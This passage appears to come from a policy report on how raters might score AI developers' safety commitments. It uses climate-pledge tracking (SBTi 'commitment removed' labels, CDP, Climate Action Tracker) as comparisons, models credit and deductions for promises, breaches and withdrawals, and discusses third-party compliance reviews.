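Ratings are also a noisy measure of how people judge a company. Jiang and colleagues relate their findings to research on how widely rating agencies disagree about the same company, including Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi's *Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?* (2022). When raters disagree widely, a company can't easily predict what it will gain or lose by disclosing more.

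### The "commitment removed" label

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a climate organization whose partners include CDP and the conservation group WWF, has tried something close to the wall of shame that Stein-Perlman argued against. The SBTi checks whether companies' targets are consistent with the Paris Agreement. A company can publicly commit to setting a target and has 24 months to submit one for approval. Until early 2023, the SBTi quietly deleted companies that missed the deadline from its online list. It now keeps them on the list, marked "commitment removed".

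Kaspereit (2025), in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, reconstructed the list month by month from archived copies of the website. The SBTi announced the change in November 2022, so companies had until the end of January 2023 to withdraw without getting the label, but few did. Among companies with available financial data, the number that had silently left rose from 68 to 79.

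Many more companies stayed and were labeled as having missed a commitment. In July 2023 the number labeled for missing a near-term commitment rose from 7 to 35, and by December it was 114. edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges* listed Amazon in the first wave. In March 2024 the SBTi extended the label to long-term net zero commitments and applied it to 245 companies at once, according to Kaspereit's data. By September 2024, 333 companies had lost a near-term commitment and 296 had lost a long-term one, though some companies were probably in both groups.

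Large companies were more likely to get the label. Companies that had received it made up more than 10% of the stock market value of all companies that had ever joined, but a considerably smaller share of their number. Kaspereit suggests one innocent reason, which is that smaller companies may be more likely to prepare a target privately, without announcing a commitment first, and join the list only when the SBTi has approved it. A company that does this never risks the label, but the public can't see whether it tried and failed.

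Some companies that lost a commitment had missed a deadline without abandoning the goal. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* counted 239 companies that lost net zero commitments made in one campaign, and nearly 60% of them still had near-term targets. BSR's *1.5°C Targets*, which puts the number at 284, lists reasons such as staff changes, corporate restructuring and confusion over the SBTi's changing methods. Some companies had made their commitments before the SBTi published its detailed guidance. Chayes and Chayes offered similar explanations for why states break treaties.

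Other companies left because they no longer wanted to meet the standard. In 2023, Standard Chartered, HSBC, ABN Amro and BNP Paribas withdrew their commitments, and press reports cited their concern that the targets would stop them from financing fossil fuels that the world still needed. RNZ (2025) reported that some New Zealand companies had met their first targets but quietly left when the requirements became harder. At least one company whose commitment had expired was still promoting its target without mentioning the expiry.

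Some companies also replaced a checkable commitment with a vaguer one. Kaspereit checked what had happened to companies that silently disappeared from the list. In later reports, some described their targets as "aligned" with science-based guidelines, and others used the words "science-based" without naming the SBTi. A reader might not notice that these companies no longer claimed to have anyone's approval. The label can't have caused this change, because these companies left the list before the label existed.

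It is less clear whether the label discouraged companies from joining. New entries to the list stopped growing between July and November 2023, when the SBTi was introducing the labels. Kaspereit doesn't know whether companies were hesitating or the SBTi had paused its updates. Any hesitation was temporary. Around the time of an early round of removals, S&P Global reported that 5,734 companies had promised to set targets. By January 2026, more than 10,000 had gone further and had their targets approved, according to SBTi (2026). The total might have grown faster without the label, but companies kept making promises even after the SBTi began publicly listing those that broke theirs.

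Investors probably gave these companies little reason to worry. The Regulatory Review's *SBTi, Climate Pledges, and Share Prices* reports on a study of S&P 500 companies, which found little evidence that joining the SBTi had affected their share prices. If investors don't value membership, losing it shouldn't lower a company's share price much either. Customers and business partners may care more, since companies use the list to check their suppliers.

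*Upcoming changes to the SBTi Target Dashboard* (Frerichs, 2026) describes a further revision to the SBTi's system, with new terms for companies' status from 24 September 2026 and descriptions of the reasons for each status. These descriptions would help readers distinguish a company that reorganized and missed a deadline from one that gave up. But a company that never made a commitment is still not listed, so it receives no label.

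### Whether companies that claim more do more

Stein-Perlman thought an AI developer with several real commitments, some of them broken, tended to be better than one with none. Researchers can test a similar claim about climate, because emissions measure a company's conduct independently of its promises.

Lyon and Maxwell describe a case where the claim was false. A voluntary US government program let electric utilities report their greenhouse gas reductions. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported reductions while their total emissions rose, and utilities outside the program cut theirs. Participants could choose to report only on individual projects, so they reported the successful ones. Anyone who took the reports as a sign of good conduct would have wrongly favored the participants.

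Later research on targets is somewhat more favorable. Kaspereit summarizes a study by Bolton and Kacperczyk, which found that companies that committed to science-based targets later reduced their emissions slightly, but had tended to emit less to begin with. He also summarizes a study by Berg and colleagues, which found no evidence that companies with such targets cut their emissions after accounting for which companies paid for outside assurance of their data. Companies with assurance reduced their emissions relative to their size by 3.3%. Outside assurance may therefore be a better sign of serious intent than a target.

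Promises may also have become a less reliable sign of good environmental performance over time. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with targets for 2020 had better environmental performance than other companies reporting to CDP, but that companies setting targets in later years tended to perform worse. They suspect that some of these later companies saw that nobody was held to account and made promises they didn't intend to keep. This fits the earlier calculation, in which careful and careless companies all make promises when the penalty for breaking one is small. If the same happened in AI, a scorecard that rewarded each new promise would soon reward companies that were less likely to keep their promises.

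### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate researchers have an advantage that AI researchers lack, because emissions have a common unit. If a company deletes its target, outsiders who know its emissions can still work out whether it would have met the target. Nobody can do this for Anthropic's old pause pledge, which depended on the company's own judgments about its models and safeguards. A common unit also makes it fairly easy to compare two companies' promises. Most people would agree that cutting emissions by 40% is more ambitious than cutting them by 20% from the same starting point, but they could disagree about whether hiring an outside reviewer is more ambitious than defending a model against foreign spies.

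Climate targets usually have a final year, by the end of which a company has either met its target or missed it. But many AI safety commitments apply only if a model becomes dangerous enough, and the developer usually decides whether it has.

Many countries require companies to publish environmental data, while legal duties to report on AI safety are newer and give companies more discretion. But Jiang and colleagues found that climate targets were more likely to disappear in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Companies there may have felt more pressure to succeed and found it safer to drop a target than to miss one. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have overstated their success because nobody was checking. California's SB 53 addresses disappearing commitments more directly by requiring large AI developers to publish and justify material changes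 to their safety frameworks.

The number of companies may matter most, since journalists overlooked 85 of 88 failed climate targets partly because there were so many companies to follow. There are few enough AI companies that a handful of watchdogs can read every safety framework closely, and a single broken or withdrawn promise can produce several articles. AI companies that break promises are therefore much more likely to be caught than the companies in the climate study. The mild consequences of breaking a climate promise are a poor guide to what an AI company should expect, and fear of criticism could deter AI companies from making promises even if it has deterred few others.

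More attention could also make AI companies keep their promises. In the climate study, companies whose emissions received more media coverage were more likely to achieve their targets and less likely to let them disappear. Targets were also less likely to disappear in countries with a freer press. These are only correlations, and the companies that journalists follow may differ in other ways.

A company that says nothing is also easier to notice when there are only a dozen companies. A manufacturer without a net zero target draws little attention because most companies have none. When the Future of Life Institute grades nine AI developers and four have no safety framework, readers can see which four.

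Lyon and Maxwell's model seems to predict that if critics punish selective disclosure, the AI developers with the best reputations for safety will be the first to go quiet. That hasn't happened. Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the institute's index, began publishing regular Risk Reports, while xAI, which has one of the lower grades, stopped answering the institute's survey. The reason may be that outsiders assume every leading developer knows how its own models performed in safety tests. Under that assumption, the model implies that a company with a good reputation can't stay quiet without arousing suspicion. The assumption is more likely to hold for common tests than for new kinds of risk, which a developer can credibly say it hasn't tested for.

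Anthropic's Roadmap isn't greenhushing either, because the company published its goals, though it declined to call them commitments. If criticism leads other AI companies to hedge in the same way, the public will be somewhat less able to hold them to their goals. But it will lose much less information than if they kept those goals private, as the companies in South Pole's survey did.

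## Scoring rules that count both ambition and breach

In reply to Stein-Perlman's objection, the LessWrong user who proposed a wall of shame suggested a fix, a table with a column for each company and a row for each thing a developer should do. A cell would be black if the company had never said it would do that thing, orange if it had promised to, and green if it was doing it. Companies would then look better for promising than for staying silent, and better still for acting.

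Stein-Perlman replied that words about the future are cheap and that companies' commitments follow no common standard, so raters should focus on something else.

His complaint fits the table as the user described it. A company that broke its promise last year would get the same orange as a company whose promise isn't due yet. Any company could therefore turn its black cells orange just by publishing a long enough document. Deducting points for broken promises would make that riskier, but too large a deduction would bring back the penalty for promising.

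### How large the deduction can be

The following model is original to this report. For each row of the table, a company earns *a* points for promising the practice and *v* points for carrying it out. It loses *b* points if a rater detects that it broke the promise. A company that neither promises nor acts scores 0.

| Company's record on one practice | Colour in the proposed table | Points | Points if a = 1, v = 3 and b = 2 |
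|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, not done | Black | 0 | 0 |
| Promise not yet due | Orange | a | 1 |
| Promise broken, breach undetected | Orange | a | 1 |
| Promise broken, breach detected | Orange | a − b | −1 |
| Done without a promise | Green | v | 3 |
| Promised and done | Green | a + v | 4 |

Suppose for now that raters detect every breach and see every good practice. A company has a chance *q* of keeping the promise if it makes one, and a chance *r* of carrying out the practice if it stays silent. Promising earns it a + qv − (1 − q)b on average and silence earns it rv, so promising pays when:

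a + qv − (1 − q)b ≥ rv

Suppose a scoring rule awards *a* points for making a promise and *v* points for acting well, and deducts *b* points for breaking the promise. A company has a 50% chance of keeping its promise if it makes one, and a 25% chance of acting well if it doesn't. If *a* is 1 and *v* is 3, its expected score is 2.5 − 0.5*b* with the promise and 0.75 without it. Promising therefore raises its expected score only if *b* is less than 3.5.

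A breach count is the special case in which a and v are both zero. A promise can then lose a company points but never earn any, so making no promise always scores at least as well.

If promising makes a company more likely to act, giving credit for practice allows a larger deduction for breach. In the example, the limit on b falls from 3.5 to 2 if there is no such credit, or if the company is just as likely to carry out the practice without promising it.

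A single deduction for every breach still discourages hard promises before easy ones. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of keeping a hard promise and a 10% chance of doing the same thing without promising it. Making the promise raises the company's expected score only if the deduction for breach is below about 2.3 points. For an easy promise, with chances of 90% and 80%, the limit is 13 points. A 3-point deduction for every breach would therefore make the hard promise lower the company's expected score, while the easy one would still raise it. Doubling both kinds of credit for the hard promise would raise its limit to about 4.6 points, but the rater would first have to judge which promises are hard.

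### What happens when raters miss breaches

Raters miss many breaches. Suppose a company gains *a* points for making a promise and loses *b* points if raters detect a breach, which they do with probability *d*. A promise the company doesn't intend to keep then earns *a* − *db* points on average. To prevent any expected gain from such promises, the rater has to set *b* to at least *a*/*d*. If *a* is 1 and raters detect half of all breaches, *b* must be at least 2.

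But a company caught breaking its commitment scores a − b. If a is 1 and b is 2, its score is −1, which puts it below a rival that promised nothing and did nothing. Stein-Perlman objected to rankings like this one. The rater can avoid them only by setting b no higher than a.

To make empty promises worthless, the deduction b must be at least a/d, where a is the credit for a promise and d is the chance that a breach is detected. To keep a company with a detected breach from ranking below one that promised nothing, b must be at most a. A rater can meet both conditions only if detection is certain or promises earn nothing. If promises earn nothing, the deduction must also be zero, and the rater is scoring only practice.

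A rater who gives credit for promises must either let some companies gain from empty promises or sometimes rank a company that broke its word below one that never gave it. The second error is easier to accept, because it need not discourage sincere companies. If the rater sets b at a/d, a company that promises scores q(a + v) on average, while one that stays silent scores rv. Promising therefore raises the average score of any company that is at least as likely to act well after promising as before.

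The misranking also occurs within single rows and need not carry over to a firm's average. Under the example's points, with b at 2, Firm A from the earlier comparison would average about 143 points across all its practices and Firm B about 26, even though raters catch Firm A in more breaches. But a journalist who writes about a single row could still mislead readers.

A more serious difficulty is that detection varies from company to company. A deduction of 2 is right for a company where raters detect half of all breaches. At a secretive company, where they detect one in ten, an empty promise still earns 0.8 points on average. At an open company, where they detect nine in ten, it loses 0.8. A rater who used the same deduction for both would give companies a reason to hide their conduct.

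### Four designs

Raters can combine credit and deductions in many ways, and most existing benchmarks use one of four designs or a mixture of them.

| Design | Easiest way to game it | What the rater has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist, with silence at zero | Publish policies that match the list | What companies' documents contain, and some evidence of conduct |
| Credit for verified practice only | Show verifiers the best examples and hide the rest | What companies actually do |
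| Separate scores for ambition and follow-through | Promise a lot and point to the ambition score | Both the promises and the conduct |
| Credit weighted by precision | Make precise promises that require little | How easily outsiders could check each promise |

### Giving silence a zero

Benchmarks in other fields show that raters can, without much difficulty, give companies a zero for disclosing nothing. Ranking Digital Rights scores internet, mobile and telecommunications companies on what they disclose about free expression and privacy. According to its *2020 Research Process*, full disclosure on an item earns 100 points, partial disclosure 50 and no disclosure 0. Researchers distinguish companies that publish nothing on a subject from those whose policies omit the information the researchers are looking for, but both get 0.

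The researchers leave an item out of a company's score if it doesn't apply to that company. Under this rule, the White House study would not have given full marks for watermarking to companies with no image or audio models. Ranking Digital Rights doesn't adjust scores for national laws that help or hinder a company, but it explains their effect alongside the score. An organization rating AI companies could treat Chinese developers the same way, giving them no points for a promise they haven't made but noting that the law already requires the precaution.

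Giving a company zero for silence is fairest when it could easily have disclosed something. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *DIB 2020 Scoring guidelines* (2020) justifies giving zero to companies that provided no relevant information by noting that every item on the alliance's list already appeared in some company's public reports. In that first edition, the alliance checked only whether companies published certain figures, not how good the figures were, which gave companies time to adapt their reporting.

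The same test would justify a zero on many AI safety practices. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75% against a median of 20%. A developer that says nothing about these matters can't plausibly argue that nobody knows what to write. The case for a zero is weaker on risk analysis and evaluation, where a company matching the best of all twelve would score only 39%.

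CDP has moved away from giving silent companies a failing grade. Portala (2022) reported in *'Far Too Many' Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* that more than 29,500 companies, worth at least $24.5 trillion, received an F that year for giving CDP no answer or too little information. CDP now marks such companies "Did not disclose", and according to its results page, companies that miss the deadline do not receive a score.

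The new label is arguably more accurate, because CDP doesn't know how these companies treat the environment. But an F placed them below every company with a D, while a company without a score drops out of any average and is easier to overlook. An AI rater who wants to be accurate without helping silent companies could print the label but count it as a zero.

Raters can often score fixed checklists from public documents, which makes the checklists cheap to run but also easy to game. CDP says its overall score reflects the quality of a company's disclosure and how mature its approach is, not its absolute environmental performance, so a company could earn a good grade while its emissions remained high. An AI company could similarly earn points for a well-written policy that its staff ignore, unless the rater also looked for evidence that they follow it.

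### Giving credit only for proof

A rater who agrees with Stein-Perlman that promises are easy to make could stop giving credit for them. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* argues that a developer that adopts a good practice should announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate that it is following it. The rater would award points only for the demonstration.

The Climate Change Performance Index, which compares 63 countries and the European Union, bases about 80% of each country's assessment on quantitative data from bodies such as the International Energy Agency, according to CCPI. Emissions count for 40% of the score, renewable energy and energy use for 20% each, and climate policy for the remaining 20%. Neither announcing a target nor missing one changes the measured part of a country's score.

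Raters of AI companies have no equivalent of national energy statistics. They can test released models, but for most other practices, such as security against theft or testing before internal use, they depend on what the company shows them, and the company can present its best-run project as typical.

A score that credits only present conduct also leaves out promises about events that haven't happened. A developer can't show that it would pause until it has a reason to, but the public has an interest in knowing beforehand whether it has promised to do so.

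A rater could soften this by withholding credit for a promise until the company shows that it kept it. The company would earn v points for carrying out a practice and a further a points if it had promised the practice in advance. An empty promise would earn nothing, and a company caught in a breach would score the same as one that had made no promise. On average, a company would earn q(a + v) for promising, the same as with a perfectly calibrated deduction, and the rater wouldn't need to estimate d.

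This moves the burden of proof from the rater to the company, but the score does not record broken promises. Someone deciding whether to trust the company's next promise would need a separate list of breaches to compare with the number of promises it has made.

### Publishing two scores

Two scores can show readers how much a company promises and how much it does. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) explains how a project that rates governments came to score promises and actions separately. When the project started in 2009, it rated only governments' targets. It later decided it also had to count the policies governments adopt to meet those targets, and since 2021 it has given targets and policies equal weight. If the average of the two ratings falls between two categories, the country gets the poorer one.

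The project rates policies against what the Paris Agreement's temperature goal requires, not against the country's own target. A country that misses an ambitious target therefore gets the same policy rating as an unambitious country with the same policies, other things being equal. In 2021, for example, Japan's domestic target was rated "Almost sufficient", while its policies, which weren't enough to meet that target, were rated one level lower, "Insufficient". The separate ratings showed readers the gap, and the more ambitious target didn't lower Japan's policy rating.

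An AI rater could copy this by scoring practices against a fixed checklist and promises against a separate standard of ambition. It could then give a follow-through score even to a company with no checkable promises, which would have no breach rate.

Climate Action Tracker also leaves net zero targets out of a country's overall rating, although it assesses how thorough and transparent they are. Its reason is that near-term action will decide whether countries meet their long-term goals. An AI rater could likewise describe a company's plans for much more capable models without letting those plans raise the company's current score.

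The project doesn't always give a country the lowest rating for lacking a target. Some developing countries haven't said what they will do without international support, so the project uses their current policies in place of the missing target. A country that promises little but acts well can therefore still get a good rating.

The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which NewClimate Institute produces with Carbon Market Watch, is stricter with companies. *Corporate Climate Responsibility* (Day, Hans and colleagues, 2025) sets out separate ratings for transparency, meaning how much a company publishes about its strategy, and integrity, meaning how good the strategy is. A company gets the lowest transparency rating if it has no emissions target for a given period or doesn't make clear which emissions its target covers. It gets the lowest integrity rating if it has no specific target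 or if its target would barely cut its emissions.

This scale gives an empty promise no more credit than making no promise. Someone rating AI companies by the same principle would leave a cell blank if a company had written only that it "may consider" pausing.

Since 2025, the monitor has also assessed whether companies' emissions over the previous five years fell fast enough. Companies that don't publish usable data fall into the category "No progress identified or insufficient data". This assessment is separate from the two headline ratings, which still depend mainly on companies' targets and their plans for industry-specific changes.

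Separate scores take a lot of work. NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026) lists 16 authors and 55 companies over four editions. Even so, the researchers rely on companies' reported emissions without verifying them.

A rater with limited time may check follow-through only on impressive promises. Climate Transparency's *Climate Policy Implementation check Methodology* (2023) describes a framework for checking whether governments carry out their climate policies. For practical reasons, Climate Transparency applied it only to policies that already had one of the two top ratings. This may be a sensible use of limited staff, but it means that only governments with strong policies can fail the check. An AI rater could avoid this problem by choosing some practices at random and checking them at every company, whether or not the company had promised them.

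Publishing two scores also leaves readers to decide how much each should count. Some readers will want a single number, and a company will quote whichever score makes it look better. When Stein-Perlman replaced his own scorecard, he said in AI Lab Watch's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He still thought the numbers were much better than nothing. His site let readers click on a cell to see the basis for it, which is probably as important as the choice of formula.

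### Giving more credit for checkable promises

A rater can also give more credit for promises whose breach outsiders could more easily detect. In the model, an empty promise earns nothing on average when the credit (a) equals the deduction (b) times the chance of detection (d). The rater can therefore keep b fixed and set the credit for each promise at bd.

Suppose the deduction for a detected breach is 2 points. A promise to publish a risk report every six months is easy to check, so the chance of detecting a breach might be 90%, and the promise would earn 1.8 points (2 × 0.9). A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards might have a 5% chance and earn 0.1. A company that missed its report and got caught would score −0.2, slightly less than the 0 it would get for promising nothing. When promises are precise, there is therefore little conflict between discouraging empty promises and ranking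 companies fairly.

Nobody knows these chances exactly, but a rater could sort promises into a few bands. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments include a specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show a company has met it. A promise with both could get full credit, one with only the goal could get half, and anything vaguer could get none.

The SaferAI ratings already reward precision, but without the deduction for breaches that this design needs.

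A precise promise can still be trivial. A company could promise to update a web page on the first Monday of every month and never miss an update. The simplest defense is to give credit only for promises that match an item on a fixed checklist, and only once per item, however many sentences the company writes about it. The rater also has to make sure that the items matter.

NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) concluded that targets for cutting emissions, even precise ones, are no longer enough on their own because incomplete data and accounting choices make them hard to interpret. None of the 20 companies it studied in detail had a climate strategy of even "reasonable" integrity. The monitor now also looks for targets tied to particular changes, such as the share of electric vehicles in a carmaker's sales. In AI, a promise to keep catastrophic risk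 below some level might be comparable to a broad emissions target, and a promise to have outsiders test every model before staff can use it might be comparable to the electric vehicle target.

Of the four designs, the fixed checklist is the most practical starting point because it includes companies that promise nothing and doesn't require inside access. But raters who use only the checklist learn little about whether companies keep their promises. Weighting promises by how easily they can be checked, and reporting conduct separately, would provide some of that information.

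### How to score a withdrawn promise

A company that expects to break a promise can delete it instead. If the rater only removes the credit, the company is scored as if it had never made the promise. It could then collect credit for years and withdraw just before the promise became hard to keep. But if the rater treats every withdrawal as a breach, a company has no reason to admit that it has changed its mind.

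Suppose a company has stopped doing something it promised, and the rater deducts *w* points for an open withdrawal. The company scores −w if it withdraws. If it keeps quiet, it scores a − db on average. Openness pays only if:

b > (a + w)/d

If a is 1 and raters detect half of all breaches, the breach penalty b has to be more than 2 when withdrawal carries no penalty, and more than 3 when withdrawal loses half a point. So a rater who penalizes withdrawals has to penalize hidden breaches considerably more.

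After the United States left the Paris Agreement and annulled its climate targets, Climate Action Tracker's *USA* page rates the country's lack of targets "Critically insufficient", the lowest category, and its policies one step higher. The country's overall rating fell from "Insufficient" to "Critically insufficient", although *CAT downgrades US to "Critically insufficient"* cites a sweeping rollback of policies as well as the annulled targets.

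The project had done something similar after the first American withdrawal. It gave the target then in place the lowest rating because the country was leaving the agreement, although the target's emissions level would have rated "Insufficient". In both cases, the government lost credit for its promise but got no further deduction, since there was no lower category.

That treatment is simple, but it gives a government no credit for withdrawing responsibly. A rater of AI companies could distinguish withdrawals by whether the company gave notice, explained its reasons and replaced the promise.

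| What the company does | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| Announces the change before the promise falls due, explains it and adopts a replacement | Remove the old credit and score the replacement |
| Announces and explains the change in time, but replaces nothing | Remove the old credit |
| Weakens the text without announcing or explaining the change | Remove the old credit and deduct w |
| Removes the promise after it has fallen due | Treat it as a breach |

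Notice is hard to define for a promise without a date, such as Anthropic's pause pledge. A rater could keep counting such a promise for a fixed period after the company withdraws it, perhaps 90 days. If the company did what it had promised not to do within that period, the rater would count a breach. This is stricter than California's SB 53, which lets a company publish a change up to 30 days after making it.

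Reasons are easy to invent, and a rater has no good way to judge whether they are sincere. But outsiders can revisit a specific reason later. If a company says it dropped a promise because no qualified reviewer was available, people can ask about the promise again once reviewers are. Stelling and colleagues found that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment.

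Replacing one commitment with another causes the most argument, because people can disagree about whether the exchange is fair, as they did over Anthropic's Risk Reports. With a fixed checklist, the rater doesn't have to decide whether it is. Anthropic would lose points in the row for pausing and gain them in the row for reporting on risk, and readers could see both changes.

These scoring rules work only if the rater compares the current text with earlier versions. Ranking Digital Rights researchers routinely assess how each company's policy has changed since the previous index. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused companies of "moving the goalposts" on pause pledges, which they could do only because they knew the earlier wording.

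### Using outside reviews to detect more breaches

Better detection makes all these choices easier. If a = 1 and the chance of detection rises from 50% to 90%, the deduction needed to make empty promises worthless falls from 2 points to about 1.1. A company that gets caught then scores about −0.1 instead of −1, just below a rival that promised nothing.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies let an independent party check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 have committed to such reviews. The reviewers would not assess whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak one could pass easily. A review can therefore support a scorecard but can't replace one.

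A review can improve conduct as well as reveal it. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. In the model, a review therefore raises both q and d.

How much a rater learns from a review depends on what the company publishes afterward. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for these reviews. At the lowest, one of the big accounting firms looks mainly at documents about how the company is organized, and the company announces only that a review took place. The review might help the company's board, but a rater can't learn from the announcement whether the company kept its promises. At the middle level, reviewers also interview staff, and the company publishes the overall result. At the highest, they examine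 technical systems too, and the company publishes a summary of the findings. At both higher levels, reviews take place every 12 months, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

No existing type of firm is ideal for reviewing AI companies' compliance. The big accounting firms know how to review compliance and handle secrets but know little about frontier AI, while organizations such as METR understand the technology but have no experience with compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two. They also warn that a reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too generous, and that employees may stay silent for fear of retaliation, loss of pay or legal trouble.

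Giving outside reviewers access also carries a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions such as tracking which files reviewers read and limiting what each reviewer can see. These would protect the company's secrets, but reviewers who see less may find fewer broken commitments.

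Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and report a breach that never happened. This can discourage companies from making promises, because each promise is one more that reviewers could wrongly judge broken. If reviewers misjudged 2% of kept promises, Firm A, which keeps 36, would on average have 0.7 false breaches on its record, while a company that promised nothing would have none. Companies should therefore have a chance to answer a finding before a rater deducts points for it. Ranking Digital Rights gives companies that chance before it settles their scores.

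Homewood and colleagues note that vague promises also cause problems for reviewers, who may have to report that they can't tell whether a company complied. They suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer definitions. A rater could then give no credit for those commitments until the company rewrites them. Homewood and colleagues also suggest replacing optional wording with conditions. For example, a company could state when it will consult outside experts instead of saying that it "may" do so.

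Because these reviews are mostly voluntary, the companies that agree to them are more likely to have their breaches detected. A scoring rule with fixed points therefore gives companies a reason to refuse review. Suppose a company earns 1 point for each promise, loses 2 for each detected breach, and keeps 90% of its promises. If a review raises the chance of detecting a breach from 30% to 90%, the company's average score per promise falls from 0.94 to 0.82, excluding any credit for practice.

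Weighting the credit by the chance of detection reverses this. The average score for a promise is then q × b × d, so the same review raises it from 0.54 to 1.62. A company that keeps only one promise in ten would rise from 0.06 to 0.18, and a company that keeps none would stay at zero. Reliable companies would gain the most from letting reviewers in, and a company that refused would get little credit for its promises, however many it made.
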